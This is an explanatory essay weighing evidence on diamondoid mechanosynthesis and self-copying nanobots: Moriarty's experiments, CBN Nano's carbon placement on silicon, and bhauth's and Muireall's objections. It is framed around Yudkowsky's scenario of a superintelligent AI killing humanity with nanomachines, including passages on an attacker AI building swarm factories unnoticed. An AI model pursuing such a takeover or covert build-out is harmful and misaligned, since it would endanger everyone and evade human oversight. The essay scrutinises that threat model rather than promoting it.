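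Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images from an atomic force microscope. Other groups had imaged diamond with the tunnelling microscope, but his team wanted to use mechanical force, and he considered the atomic force microscope essential for that. He knew of one paper in which another group had used it to image diamond in atomic detail. Without such images, nobody could have checked whether a dimer was in the right place.

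The microscope's tip was part of the trouble. The last few atoms at its end determine what the microscope can image and manipulate, and they often get knocked out of place. On silicon, an operator can repair the tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface, which leaves it with a fresh silicon end. Diamond is too hard for this, so Moriarty's team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back, which he called "a frustratingly slow process".

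Preparing a good diamond surface was also difficult, and takes much more work than preparing a silicon one. Researchers clean silicon by heating it to about 1,200 °C with an electric current and letting it cool, which routinely produces large areas that are flat to the atom.

After about a year the team switched to silicon and did much better. titotal describes the main result as a mechanical switch that the experimenters operated with the tip. Pressing on the surface could change it from one state to another, but the tip delivered no atoms, so this wasn't yet a step towards building anything.

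titotal thought the case showed how easily theorists miss practical problems, and concluded that the calculations about tools for diamond had been "completely useless" for building a nanofactory, at least until imaging improved. The first point seems right, since none of the calculated energies would have warned anyone about repairing tips on a separate piece of metal. The second now looks too harsh.

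titotal also asked Moriarty about Yudkowsky's scenario. Moriarty replied that "we are a long, long, loooong way" from it. Thirty-three years after the xenon letters, nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. Researchers mostly pushed, pulled or slid atoms across a surface, and he considered it much more complicated to pick one up and drop it routinely. "Marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon," he wrote. He was judging how far the field had got by 2023, and physicists who expect much faster progress from AI could agree with every word of it.

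### The research moves into a company

titotal could find hardly any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis in the literature after 2013 and judged the research "fairly dead at the moment". titotal allowed that it might revive if someone invented a reliable way to image the surface.

Some of the people involved had stopped publishing but were still working. *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on the blog Somewhereville, gives an insider's account of Nanofactory Corporation, which one researcher joined in 2008 alongside two leading proponents of diamondoid nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it is now CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. Another post on the blog, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), explains that patent applications had replaced journal articles. A search of the scientific literature in 2023 would therefore have made the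 field look less active than it was.

The company's first experimental paper, on molecules that could serve as tools on a silicon surface, appeared in August 2025. Four months later, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) described the method that made the next results possible. The method deals with Moriarty's persistent problem of not knowing what was on the end of the tip.

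An ordinary scanning probe microscope has a sharp tip and a flat sample. The company's researchers instead made the probe flat, with an end of clean silicon tens of nanometres across, and scattered tall, narrow molecules over the sample below it. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing tip that images the probe and can also react with it, so the building takes place on the probe. If a molecule is used up, the operator moves to another one of known structure. The researchers could clean a dirty probe at least a dozen times by heating it to 1,200 °C.

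The molecule resembles what the 2004 paper described. It is an adamantane cage with a germanium atom at the top and a pair of carbon atoms attached to the germanium. Three legs hold it upright, and an iodine atom covers the reactive end until the operator removes the iodine with a voltage. The new tools are therefore diamondoid in the chemist's narrow sense, although nothing built with them is. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview from 2026, notes that Freitas and Merkle co-authored the three main papers on the method and traces the experiments back to their decades of theoretical work.

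Barrera and colleagues first used the uncovered molecule to remove a chosen hydrogen atom from the probe. They set the voltage to zero, brought the two sides together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre and checked the image after each one. Calculations suggest this works in extreme cold because the barrier that keeps the hydrogen in place, about 1.2 eV at a distance, shrinks as the molecule approaches and finally disappears.

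Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then placed carbon on silicon, as described in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They started with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses, leaving two reactive sites. They pressed the carbon pair against these sites, and when they withdrew, the bond to germanium usually broke and the carbon stayed on the silicon. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. They also pressed a second pair onto one already there to form a chain of four carbon atoms, then built two such chains side by side.

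The old problem of getting the tool to release its cargo appears here too. The calculated strength of the germanium-carbon bond was 5.200 eV, and that of the new silicon-carbon bond was 5.139 eV, so by those figures the tool should have kept its cargo slightly more often than not. In the laboratory, it released the cargo at least nine times in ten when placing a first or second pair. This shows that small differences in calculated energy can be a bad guide to what happens when the tool is pulled away. It doesn't prove the 2006 simulation right, because that simulation involved a different surface and a tool with two germanium atoms instead of one.

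Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same carbon tool on bare silicon, with no hydrogen to limit where the carbon could attach. The tool deposited its carbon only about half the time. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead, a version of the failure that the 2004 simulations had predicted for diamond. To remove silicon deliberately, the researchers replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which binds the cargo more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom on every attempt, and they used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size.

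| Operation on silicon | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
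| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the modified tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These success rates are impressive for single operations, but errors compound quickly. Multiplying the four rates for the double chain gives about a 70 per cent chance of placing eight carbon atoms without a mistake. At 97 per cent per step, the best rate for placing carbon, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about one time in twenty. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that a medical robot a micron across would contain many billions of atoms, so a factory would need far better accuracy or a way to find and repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues made a small start on repair when they removed a misplaced silicon atom.

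The conditions are also far from those in a factory. The carbon experiments took place at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) in an ultra-high vacuum, with one molecule performing one operation at a time. Removing silicon also worked at 77 kelvin, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen. All the researchers are or were affiliated with the company, which wants to commercialise the technique. It treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, so outsiders can't easily check the images.

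AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes less closely related work, a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that uses AI to manipulate individual molecules. Moriarty had suggested using machine learning in this way and to repair tips automatically, and it could save much tedious labour.

Atomic Machines has raised $250 million (Popa, *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, 2026). Despite its name, the company doesn't assemble anything atom by atom. Atomic Machines' *The Matter Compiler* advertises a factory that turns digital designs into working micro-machines, and the founder, Holden (2026), describes their features as "measured in microns". A micron is several thousand atoms across.

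Mechanosynthesis is therefore no longer "fairly dead". Researchers can now put carbon where they want it on silicon and build a little further on top of it. Moriarty's remark about three-dimensional structures also needs a small amendment, because a four-carbon chain rising from the surface is arguably the beginning of one. For diamond itself, titotal's description still fits. The company's published experiments put carbon on silicon, so even the first of the Collaboration's four steps remains unfinished, three years after the group had hoped to complete the third.

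### Slow progress and physical possibility

One team worked on diamond for ten months with the microscopes available in 2008, and gave up because it couldn't see the surface well enough. The team hardly tested the reactions themselves, so the years without results aren't evidence that diamond machines are impossible. titotal called the project good-faith research and pointed out that most ideas that look good in theory fail in practice. titotal also observed that it is very hard to prove a technology won't work unless it breaks the laws of physics, and that failing to prove it impossible doesn't make it inevitable.

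The later results support that caution. Much of what had seemed to block progress was a problem with the microscope's tips, and a different arrangement of the microscope solved much of it on silicon. Money probably helped too, since the paper by Cowie and colleagues has 47 authors and support from the Canadian government and the parent company, whereas the Collaboration had one experimental team.

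Still, the slow progress suggests that the work is difficult. Eighteen years passed between the start of Moriarty's project and the company's researchers' first report of placing carbon pairs on silicon. Researchers ran into obstacles that the published calculations had not identified, and the successful method depended on details such as where the hydrogen was on the surface. This is evidence against a working design coming straight from theory. It is weaker evidence about what a much more capable designer could do with its own laboratory. Kokotajlo objected on these grounds that the failure of an amateur's first guess about nanotechnology was "very little evidence" about a million superintelligences.

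Kokotajlo and titotal drew very different conclusions about diamond from the same history. Kokotajlo put the chance that a general-purpose, self-copying nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible in principle at about 80 per cent. titotal put it between 0 and 10 per cent, because a single unworkable step would make the whole process fail and calculations had already revealed several candidates for such a step. The new experiments should probably raise titotal's figure a little, since one of those candidates was the tool's failure to let go, and researchers have now largely overcome that on silicon. The experiments do much less to support Kokotajlo's 80 per cent, which concerns an entire factory. They also don't answer bhauth's chemical objections to diamond machines that copy themselves outdoors, since all of this work takes place in a vacuum.

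Kokotajlo's and titotal's views were much closer when they allowed any material. Kokotajlo gave a 95 per cent probability to a nanofactory far more impressive and programmable than ordinary life. titotal gave a probability of more than 95 per cent to something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria and viruses, but had no idea how impressive it could get.

In Yudkowsky's story (item 2), proteins build the first machinery, not a microscope, so defenders can reasonably say that trouble with microscope tips is no obstacle. titotal replied that the tools' chemistry is the same whatever holds them. A machine built from proteins would still have to stop two loaded tools from sticking together, and titotal doubted that a "wiggly" biological arm would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Cells can make proteins in huge numbers, which would help with the Collaboration's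 third step, but the first step, getting carbon to stay on diamond when the tool lets go, would be just as hard.

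## Whether a diamond-based machine could copy itself outdoors

Researchers have placed carbon atoms at chosen positions on silicon, working in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 kelvin, with an operator who moved to a fresh tool whenever one was used up. Yudkowsky's machines would have to do something comparable in the jet stream, inside a body the size of a bacterium. bhauth's spring 2023 post is the most detailed attack on this part of the scenario, premise 4 of the argument.

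bhauth uses "nanobots" to mean microscopic self-copying machines that differ from all life in some fundamental mechanism and are superior because of it. This definition excludes a modified bacterium. It also excludes a diamond machine that works perfectly well but has no advantage over a bacterium. bhauth allows that an AI might have other plausible ways to kill most of humanity, and claims only that worrying about grey goo is "a waste of time".

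Several of the post's fifteen points concern designs that hardly anyone in the dispute was defending, such as machines that melt metal like a 3D printer. The points that matter for diamond form a chain:

1. Adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive intermediates, the short-lived substances that form partway through a reaction.
2. Those intermediates require a vacuum or extreme conditions.
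3. A microscopic machine living in air or water can maintain neither.
4. Controlled chemistry therefore requires flexible molecules in water, like enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions in cells.
5. A machine full of such molecules is more or less a cell already, and rigid positioning arms would add nothing useful.

### A vacuum inside a germ-sized machine

Each carbon atom in diamond has four strong bonds, so diamond reacts with very little. To build on it, a tool has to remove an atom from the surface and bring in a new carbon that will bond on contact. The few forms of carbon that are reactive enough include carbocations (which are short of electrons), carbanions (which have a spare pair) and radicals (which have one unpaired electron). bhauth accepts that chemists can use these forms to make small molecules with a diamond structure at ordinary temperatures, but says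 the yields are mediocre and the reactive compounds would destroy any conceivable enzyme. Outdoors, these compounds would mostly react with oxygen or water before they could bond to the diamond.

Drexler would probably agree with much of this. The Foresight Institute, which promotes his ideas, describes his nanofactories as working in a vacuum with reactive molecular fragments. The need for a vacuum is a much bigger problem for Yudkowsky's airborne machines than for a factory on a bench, which can have thick walls, large pumps and purified supplies. Drexler has also called the grey-goo scenarios "popular fantasies" that grew out of a few statements in his first book, and said that the ideas behind those statements were obsolete within a few years.

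The third step in the argument concerns size. A machine that copies itself has to take in carbon dioxide and water and pass material between its compartments, and bhauth thinks some gas would inevitably leak in each time. Pumping it out would take too much energy, if a pump that small is even possible. At sea level, about three billion air molecules strike each square nanometre of a surface every second, so a port of that area would admit roughly three thousand of them if it opened for a millionth of a second. High temperatures wouldn't help either, because tiny objects lose heat so quickly that one corner of the machine couldn't stay hot while the rest stayed cool.

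Commenters suggested ways round this. One proposed building parts in an oxygen-free compartment. bhauth replied that cells do have structures resembling airlocks, but some leakage would remain. Another pointed out that electricity and mechanical motion can cross a vacuum wall without anything opening. That would help to power the machine but not to supply it with carbon, which has to enter as matter. A third imagined a tiny chamber that fills with filtered carbon dioxide, clamps shut and turns the gas into graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms.

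None of them calculated a leak rate or how much energy a pump would use, and neither did bhauth. This matters because bhauth uses "too much energy" to mean too much to compete with ordinary life. A wasteful machine might still run on sunlight, but it would have to make up for the waste in some other way, for instance by being inedible to all existing organisms.

Other materials might avoid the need for a vacuum. A commenter under Richard Jones's *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* objected that Drexler's book was not only about diamond, and that it lays the groundwork for building other covalent solids in solution, or by folding long molecules and fastening them with extra bonds. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, is sympathetic to Drexler but thinks hardly anything except diamondoid is stiff enough for the machines Drexler had in mind.

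A finished diamond part would be much easier to keep intact outdoors than to grow there. In an older LessWrong exchange, *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, one side warned that the surface of a very small diamond crystal spontaneously rearranges into graphite. The other side replied that adamantane, whose outer bonds all end in hydrogen, can melt at 270 °C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. A small diamond part covered in hydrogen could probably survive outdoors, if something could make it there.

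### Smalley's enzymes and Drexler's arms

bhauth's fourth link comes from an older quarrel, and the post opens with a quotation from it. Richard Smalley, an American chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, attacked Drexler's ideas in *Scientific American* in September 2001. As Rintamaki recounts it, Smalley made two objections. There would be no room for all the "fingers" needed to control a reaction (he put the number of atoms involved at about ten), and the atoms would stick to whatever was holding them. Drexler replied in an open letter, reproduced in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, that proposed assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers, any more than enzymes and ribosomes do.

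Smalley also argued that anything able to control atoms well enough would have to activate one molecule, bring in another and "massage the two" until they reacted as desired, so it would need to be "something very much like an enzyme". He and Drexler had their last exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Rintamaki thinks that Drexler won the argument but that American government funding went almost entirely to Smalley's kind of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thinks Smalley invented an unworkable approach and then argued against it.

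bhauth takes Smalley's side and explains what follows from needing enzymes. An enzyme has to change shape in order to grip a molecule properly, and also in order to use the energy of one reaction to drive another. It can do so only if some of its internal bonds are weak. Weak bonds fail when heated, so although some organisms grow at 100 °C, bhauth says that life at 200 °C is impossible. Most enzymes also rely on water to keep their shape.

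If an enzyme were mounted on a rigid arm, its working end would still shake violently at room temperature, so the arm couldn't place anything accurately. With a rigid tool, the arm would have no way to detect whether the reaction had happened. bhauth concludes that the machine would need enzymes, ribosomes to make them and a supply of amino acids, all of which a cell already has. The arms would be needed only to make more arms, which bhauth calls "a redundant side system to enzymatic life".

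Thomas Kwa, who wrote the most popular reply and said he was no expert in chemistry, complained that bhauth had hardly engaged with Drexler's calculations. As he understood it, a machine that places each atom where the blueprint requires doesn't need a catalyst to pick out the right molecule. bhauth at first replied only that this "does not follow", then explained why in a later comment. For a reaction to happen, the molecules have to pass through a state of higher free energy. The height of that barrier is ΔG = ΔH − TΔS, where ΔH is the enthalpy (roughly, the energy needed to strain and break bonds), T the temperature and ΔS the change in entropy. Holding two molecules in the right position addresses the entropy term, because they no longer have to find each other, but it leaves the enthalpy term, which a catalyst often lowers.

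Kwa then brought up the tooltips designed to place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. These look nothing like enzymes, and researchers had simulated them in some detail. bhauth replied that the post already dealt with them, because they need a high vacuum.

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 support Kwa's point about enzymes and bhauth's point about the vacuum. The germanium-tipped tools needed no enzyme to place carbon on silicon or pull off hydrogen. But the tools are extremely reactive, and people made them in advance and used them inside a vacuum chamber. The researchers also took images to check the results, a kind of sensing that bhauth said a bare arm couldn't do.

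An organic chemist writing as skillissuer disagreed with part of the fourth link for a different reason. In a note that titotal added to the December 2023 article *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, skillissuer explained that some small, fully covalent catalysts do the same job as enzymes without changing shape much. Stiffness can even make a catalyst more active, as long as the stiff parts don't get in the way of the molecules it has to bind. These small catalysts are usually less active than enzymes, and skillissuer thought it often better to leave "some wiggle room". So bhauth goes too far in saying that catalysts must flex, but this doesn't show that a stiff catalyst could add carbon to diamond.

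### How a diamond shell could divide

A bacterium divides by growing and pinching in two, which requires it to cut its own wall and insert new material. bhauth says nothing can remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, and asks how a nanobot with a diamond shell would replicate.

A rigid shell doesn't always stop a cell from dividing. A diatom lives in a glassy case made of two overlapping halves. When it divides, each daughter keeps one half and grows another to fit. But diatoms grow their glass from silica dissolved in water. Diamond doesn't form that way, and bhauth also denies that anyone could make interlocking pieces of it.

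A machine might instead build its copy outside itself. Yudkowsky seems to have had something like this in mind in December 2023, when he described airborne "cell-engines" with solid shells and "manipulator ports". The reactive intermediates can't survive in open air, so the parent would first have to enclose the building site. Whether it builds the copy inside or outside itself, the parent has to open its vacuum or build another one next to it.

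Repair is a related difficulty. skillissuer pointed out that when a protein breaks, a cell can cut it back into amino acids and reuse them. A broken diamondoid part has no similarly easy places to cut, and taking it apart atom by atom would take far more energy.

### Too many points for the audience

Kwa later criticized bhauth's method of argument. Kwa wrote that on a site with few chemists, a post that makes many quick points, each with subtleties only an expert can judge, is bound to cause misunderstandings. Answering every point in a reasonable time forced Kwa to write less clearly and accurately too. Kwa would have preferred a few carefully chosen points that laypeople could follow, and thought the one about positioning arms deserved its own article. By then bhauth had learned more chemistry and biology, and said that none of the points had changed.

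Another commenter liked the individual points but thought the whole argument weak, because it needs too many of them to be right at once. If ten steps each have a 90 per cent chance of being correct, all ten are correct only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Yudkowsky had used the same rule of probability against detailed forecasts. The objection weakens bhauth's argument less than the commenter suggested, since a mistake about metal surfaces would not affect the argument about diamond. If each of the five links has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all five are correct is about 59 per cent. The links also aren't independent. If life has explored most of the useful chemistry available on Earth, as bhauth believes, several of them are likely to be right together.

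Donald Hobson, a frequent critic in the thread, objected that one working plan is enough to make nanobots possible, whereas bhauth needs every plan to fail. When it was suggested that a superintelligence might find something else, bhauth replied sarcastically that it might also find a way to travel faster than light, or a unicorn that grants three wishes. bhauth's serious point was that people can plan and predict only because they can usually tell a vague possibility from a known method. That is fair, but how well someone can tell the two apart depends on how well they know the field. bhauth claimed to be well placed to see solutions if there were any, which readers without the same training had to take on trust.

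### Why life has no diamond parts

In December 2023, bhauth and Yudkowsky gave very different answers to the question of why, if diamond is so useful, no animal has diamond teeth.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that natural selection can reach a design only through small mutations that each help at the time, whereas an engineer can change several things at once so that they work together. His example is the freely rotating wheel, because a wheel and its bearing are each useless without the other. He knew of only three cases in which life had produced one. The two he named are ATP synthase, the rotating protein that makes the cell's energy carrier, and the motor that turns a bacterium's flagellum, or tail.

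In a comment under titotal's December article, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw little reason to think enzymes for making diamond would be physically difficult. They might just require "3 things to go right simultaneously", which would be very unlikely to happen through evolution. Even if it did happen, he wrote, the resulting speck of diamond probably wouldn't be in a part of the body whose weakness had been killing the animal, so natural selection wouldn't favor it.

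bhauth replied in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023) that the obstacle is chemical. Growing or removing diamond takes highly reactive intermediates, and making those takes extreme conditions inside a container far larger than a cell. Bone mineral is different because calcium and phosphate ions dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. Three simultaneous mutations would be no great feat compared with some things that have evolved, in bhauth's opinion, and they still wouldn't produce diamond.

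bhauth also thought that Yudkowsky had counted the wheels wrongly, and gave a list of proteins that rotate. Besides ATP synthase and the flagellar motor, each of which comes in several versions, it includes:

- helicases, which unwind DNA
- RNA polymerase, which copies DNA into RNA
- TrwB, which moves DNA across membranes
- the Rho factor, which makes bacteria stop copying a gene
- the RecA family, which repairs DNA

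According to bhauth, rotation is rare in living things mainly because a protein that moves back and forth is usually smaller and works just as well. Large wheels face different problems, since blood vessels can't keep turning and there are few smooth surfaces to roll on. A commenter objected that propellers, gears and turbines don't need roads, and that an intelligent designer could solve the blood vessel problem.

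Yudkowsky's count of freely rotating wheels may still be about right, because several of the proteins on the list follow the twist of a DNA strand or act in turn around a ring, rather than spinning like a wheel on an axle. But the flagellar motor and ATP synthase show that evolution can sometimes assemble parts that are useless separately, perhaps because each part first did something else. The scarcity of wheels is weak evidence that animals lack diamond teeth only through bad luck.

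### The fourth carbon

A commenter under bhauth's second post asked what chemical obstacle would stop an enzyme from growing a diamond by repeatedly removing a hydrogen and adding a carbon. Enzymes routinely join carbon atoms, for example when cells build fats.

bhauth's answer was that enzymes do this with help from neighbouring groups of atoms. Under mild conditions, the carbon being joined always has something next to it, often an oxygen, that steadies the intermediate. The most important reaction of this kind in cells is the aldol reaction. The inside of a diamond has no such groups, only carbon.

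It is especially hard to attach a fourth carbon to a carbon atom that is already bonded to three others. Carbon makes four bonds, and many of the usual reactions move a hydrogen and form a temporary double bond, which takes up two of them. An atom at the surface of a growing diamond may already have three bonds to carbons locked in the lattice, so it has only one left and can't form a double bond. The remaining routes go through radicals or something similar, and these always have high energy.

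The commenter admitted having "failed to properly consider the 4th carbon problem" and now thought the task "VERY hard to do with enzymes", but did not call it impossible. The commenter could still think of a few routes, all with problems. One was to react a carbocation with an electron-rich partner, though an enzyme would struggle to make and stabilise the carbocation. Another, suggested by a second participant, was a reaction that removes a hydrogen from each of two carbons and joins them, which tends to need very strong oxidising agents. Some natural enzymes do oxidise strongly, but the diamond blocks more than half the space around the atom, leaving little room for both the oxidising machinery and the carbon.

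This exchange is the dispute's best evidence on why life has no diamond parts, and it favours bhauth. Yudkowsky offered no reaction pathway, and someone who had expected one to exist changed their mind after looking at the details. But the evidence applies to enzymes in water. It doesn't count against a tool that works in a vacuum, and Yudkowsky could still argue that evolution had no way to arrive at one.

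His wider claim about evolution is also sound. titotal agreed that removing the constraints on evolution almost by definition allows something better. Even bhauth claimed to have designed a more efficient way of fixing carbon dioxide than any that organisms use. That claim is hard to reconcile with bhauth's rule, in the same post, that a good idea for a cell is usually impossible, useless or already in use somewhere.

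After biologists began warning about *mirror life* in late 2024, a commenter asked whether it changed bhauth's mind. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Nobody has made one, but if it is possible, evolution has left a whole class of workable organisms unused. bhauth replied that mirror organisms would be no more capable or efficient than ordinary ones, only perhaps harder for immune systems to deal with, and that people should not make them. The example weakens the idea that life has tried everything, but it doesn't make diamond-based machines more plausible, because a mirror-image cell would face the same chemistry as an ordinary one.

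### Friction and shaking in Drexler's machines

bhauth's argument concerns whether a diamond machine could live outdoors. Muireall asked whether Drexler's machines would perform as he calculated even in a clean vacuum. In an EA Forum comment that predates bhauth's post, Muireall listed places where measurements and simulations since 1992 seem to disagree with *Nanosystems*. Some of the best bearings that anyone has found are carbon nanotubes nested inside one another, and their friction appears to be worse than Drexler's figures by orders of magnitude.

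Muireall complained more broadly that Drexler mostly analysed parts one at a time. A stiff arm is of limited use if the workpiece sways relative to it, and a small wobble at the base of a lever becomes a large one at the end. Surfaces that touch without bonding also lose energy as vibration, and a complete machine has a great many such surfaces.

Drexler's supporters had long considered friction. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle, traces the problem of small parts sticking together back to at least 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry. The Foresight Institute's *Towards frictionless nanomachines* quotes Drexler's claim that atomically precise surfaces can slide against each other with low friction and negligible wear. Hall (2000), in *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings*, welcomed an experiment by John Cumings and Alex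 Zettl in which nested nanotubes slid easily, and noted that a commentary published with it credited Drexler with foreseeing the technique.

That experiment shows that such bearings can exist, but Muireall was asking how much energy they lose. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) made this easier to estimate by calculating drag from the random jiggling in a simulation, which works even when the simulation is too short to show the bearing slow down. Their method deals with bearings rather than whole machines, in which neighbouring parts can cause unexpected energy losses. StatNano's *How Proximity Steals Energy from Nanoresonators* reports that physicists in Lausanne found tiny vibrating devices losing energy to insulating material they never touched, because of trapped electric charge. Those devices are so well isolated that very small losses are detectable, so the effect may be too small to matter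 for Drexler's gears.

The most technical argument was about the mechanical computer that Drexler proposed to control the arms. The computer consists of rods that slide at right angles to one another, and the position of one rod determines whether another can move. An error occurs if a rod is out of place by about 0.7 nanometres. Muireall objected that Drexler had calculated how much each rod would vibrate from heat but not how much the whole rod would slide.

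The *fluctuation–dissipation theorem* relates friction to random motion. The same collisions that slow an object down also push it around at random. For a drag coefficient γ at temperature T, the strength of the random force is 4kTγ, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so more friction means a stronger random force. Using Drexler's own figure for energy loss, Muireall found that a rod would typically wander by about 0.7 nanometres, which is enough to cause an error. Drexler's figure was about the best that flawless solid diamond could achieve, and Muireall expected a real assembly of sliding rods to be around a thousand times worse.

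The commenter anithite replied that the design holds the rods in place. If one end of a rod had a covalent bond to the frame, the rod could shift by 0.7 nanometres only by breaking that bond, which heat at room temperature doesn't normally do. Muireall conceded that the first version of the objection was wrong if the mechanism worked as Drexler described, but argued that whatever holds the rod also shakes. Gripping the rod more tightly and more quickly also adds noise, because of the uncertainty principle. Drexler's numbers came so close to this quantum limit that Muireall thought they couldn't be right, "or even within a couple of orders of magnitude of right".

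By the end, they agreed that a slower and larger version would eventually work. Muireall doubted that it could compete with ordinary transistors, and later published an argument that the energy loss must be at least a hundred to a thousand times what Drexler had assumed. Kwa couldn't judge who was right and opened a prediction market on the question.

Rintamaki reached a similar middle position in a 2024 review. The mathematics of *Nanosystems* seems to work "enough to be interesting", even if the machines would be slower or weaker than the book suggests, but there were only a handful of relevant experiments. Rintamaki found that the book already answered many of Richard Jones's objections about shaking and errors, but considered even Drexler's design for an assembler arm, with about four million atoms, poorly understood. Rintamaki had hoped to prove Drexler right in the laboratory, which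 gives some weight to the admission that the machines would perform worse than the book suggests.

None of this rules out machines better than cells. Muireall wouldn't have been surprised by machines a hundred times as productive as biology at making the sorts of things biology already makes, but thought a machine that could make almost anything would be much harder to build.

### How close cells are to the limit

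Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the energy efficiency of brains and computers, made an objection that would apply to nanobots of any material. He argued that cells already turn energy into copies of themselves about as efficiently as physics allows, so nanobots might be possible but couldn't have a large advantage over cells. He considered this argument stronger than any in bhauth's post.

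Another commenter cited the physicist Jeremy England's calculation that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum heat that thermodynamics permits for its growth rate, durability and change in internal order. That is impressively close for something that can double in twenty minutes. But the calculation only limits heat, and it takes the bacterium's growth rate and durability as given, so it doesn't set a maximum speed at which other designs could copy themselves.

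Hobson answered that modern solar panels easily beat photosynthesis. bhauth disputed the comparison, saying that plants turn light into the cell's energy carriers slightly more efficiently than typical panels produce electricity. bhauth added that anyone comparing panels with the sugar a plant makes should include the energy needed to capture carbon dioxide from air, split water and turn the results into chemicals. That seems right for a machine that has to build itself out of air, since it needs carbon as well as power.

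Cannell made the same claim about computing, which matters because an AI without people needs something to run on. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, or about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell put the practical minimum for fast and reliable erasure nearer 1 electronvolt and argued that brains come close to it. The commenter DaemonicSigil replied that most of the extra energy goes toward reliability, and that erasing a hundred bits together could spread that energy across them. Erasing all hundred would take about 50kT + 100kT ln 2, or a little over 1kT per bit instead of 50kT. Muireall objected that bits which can only be erased a hundred at a time aren't really a hundred bits. DaemonicSigil then pointed to circuits that recover most of their energy when they switch, and Cannell classed these as a form of reversible computing,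 with its own drawbacks.

Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, efficiency alone doesn't decide which organism wins. A commenter under bhauth's second post observed that a species can sit at an optimum and still lose to a competitor. Energy often isn't what limits growth, either. bhauth noted that a shortage of iron frequently limits algae and bacteria. A machine made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen wouldn't be limited by that shortage. But all known life needs iron, largely because many enzymes use it to drive reactions, and nobody in the exchange explained how a machine without metals would do the same chemistry.

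### Copying wet and building dry

In one of the better replies to bhauth, a commenter accepted that diamond machines might copy themselves more slowly than bacteria, and suggested that an AI should then use both. Modified organisms would do the copying and gather raw materials, while dry machinery would do the few steps that biology can't and make the valuable products. Chip factories already work on this principle. Newer ones use more energy and material per transistor, which is worthwhile because the transistors are better.

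*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, another LessWrong post, goes further and argues that Drexler's machines aren't needed. People are made of biological nanomachines, and they already build power stations and chip factories. A designed species might build such things by instinct, since DNA can store about 215 petabytes per gram, which is ample room for the blueprints. The post predicts that growth would be slower than in grey-goo stories, where machines double within days, but still extremely fast. Biologists are far from knowing how to design such an organism.

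The commenter who had conceded the fourth-carbon problem made the same point more modestly, saying that most biotechnology has no use for diamond and that people could manufacture any diamond a living system did need by conventional means and add it. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong commenter, thought that Yudkowsky's machines didn't have to copy themselves, because something larger could produce them, much as a queen ant produces workers.

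bhauth's chain has little force against a swarm of that kind, because the vacuum, the reactive carbon and the pumps could all stay inside the factory. The price is that the swarm no longer grows by itself. If a factory made a billion germ-sized machines a second, it would need about a quarter of a year to make one million for each person on Earth, so an attacker in a hurry would want many factories, and would have to build and supply them without anyone noticing.

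## Whether stronger chemical bonds make a deadlier machine

A factory-made swarm doesn't have to copy itself, but it still needs some advantage over ordinary germs. Yudkowsky usually attributed this advantage to chemical bonds. He argued that only weak forces hold living things together ("static cling, basically"), while a designed machine could use covalent bonds throughout and so be much tougher and more powerful.

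titotal found him making this claim for about fifteen years, and for several purposes. In an early LessWrong essay it was an example of evolution's bad design, next to the human retina. Elsewhere he gave it as a reason why anyone could have foreseen, even before Drexler published his technical work, that molecular machines would have higher power densities than biology. In a TED talk he spoke of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology".

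On Twitter he applied his claim about stronger bonds to killing people. He wrote that algae are tiny solar-powered factories whose proteins are held together only by van der Waals forces, and that a superintelligence could repurpose their ribosomes to build more strongly bonded things that would easily kill everyone. In November 2023 he replaced "diamondoid" with "covalently bonded", which made the claim part of the machines' name. On 6 December titotal published an article arguing that the claim was false.

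### How a protein holds together

The ribosome builds a protein by joining amino acids into a chain, and every bond along the chain is covalent. The chain then folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Parts of it line up in sheets or coil into helices, with hydrogen bonds between neighbouring stretches. A mixture of forces holds the shape in place, including covalent bonds called *disulfide bridges*, which can form between pairs of sulphur atoms in distant parts of the chain.

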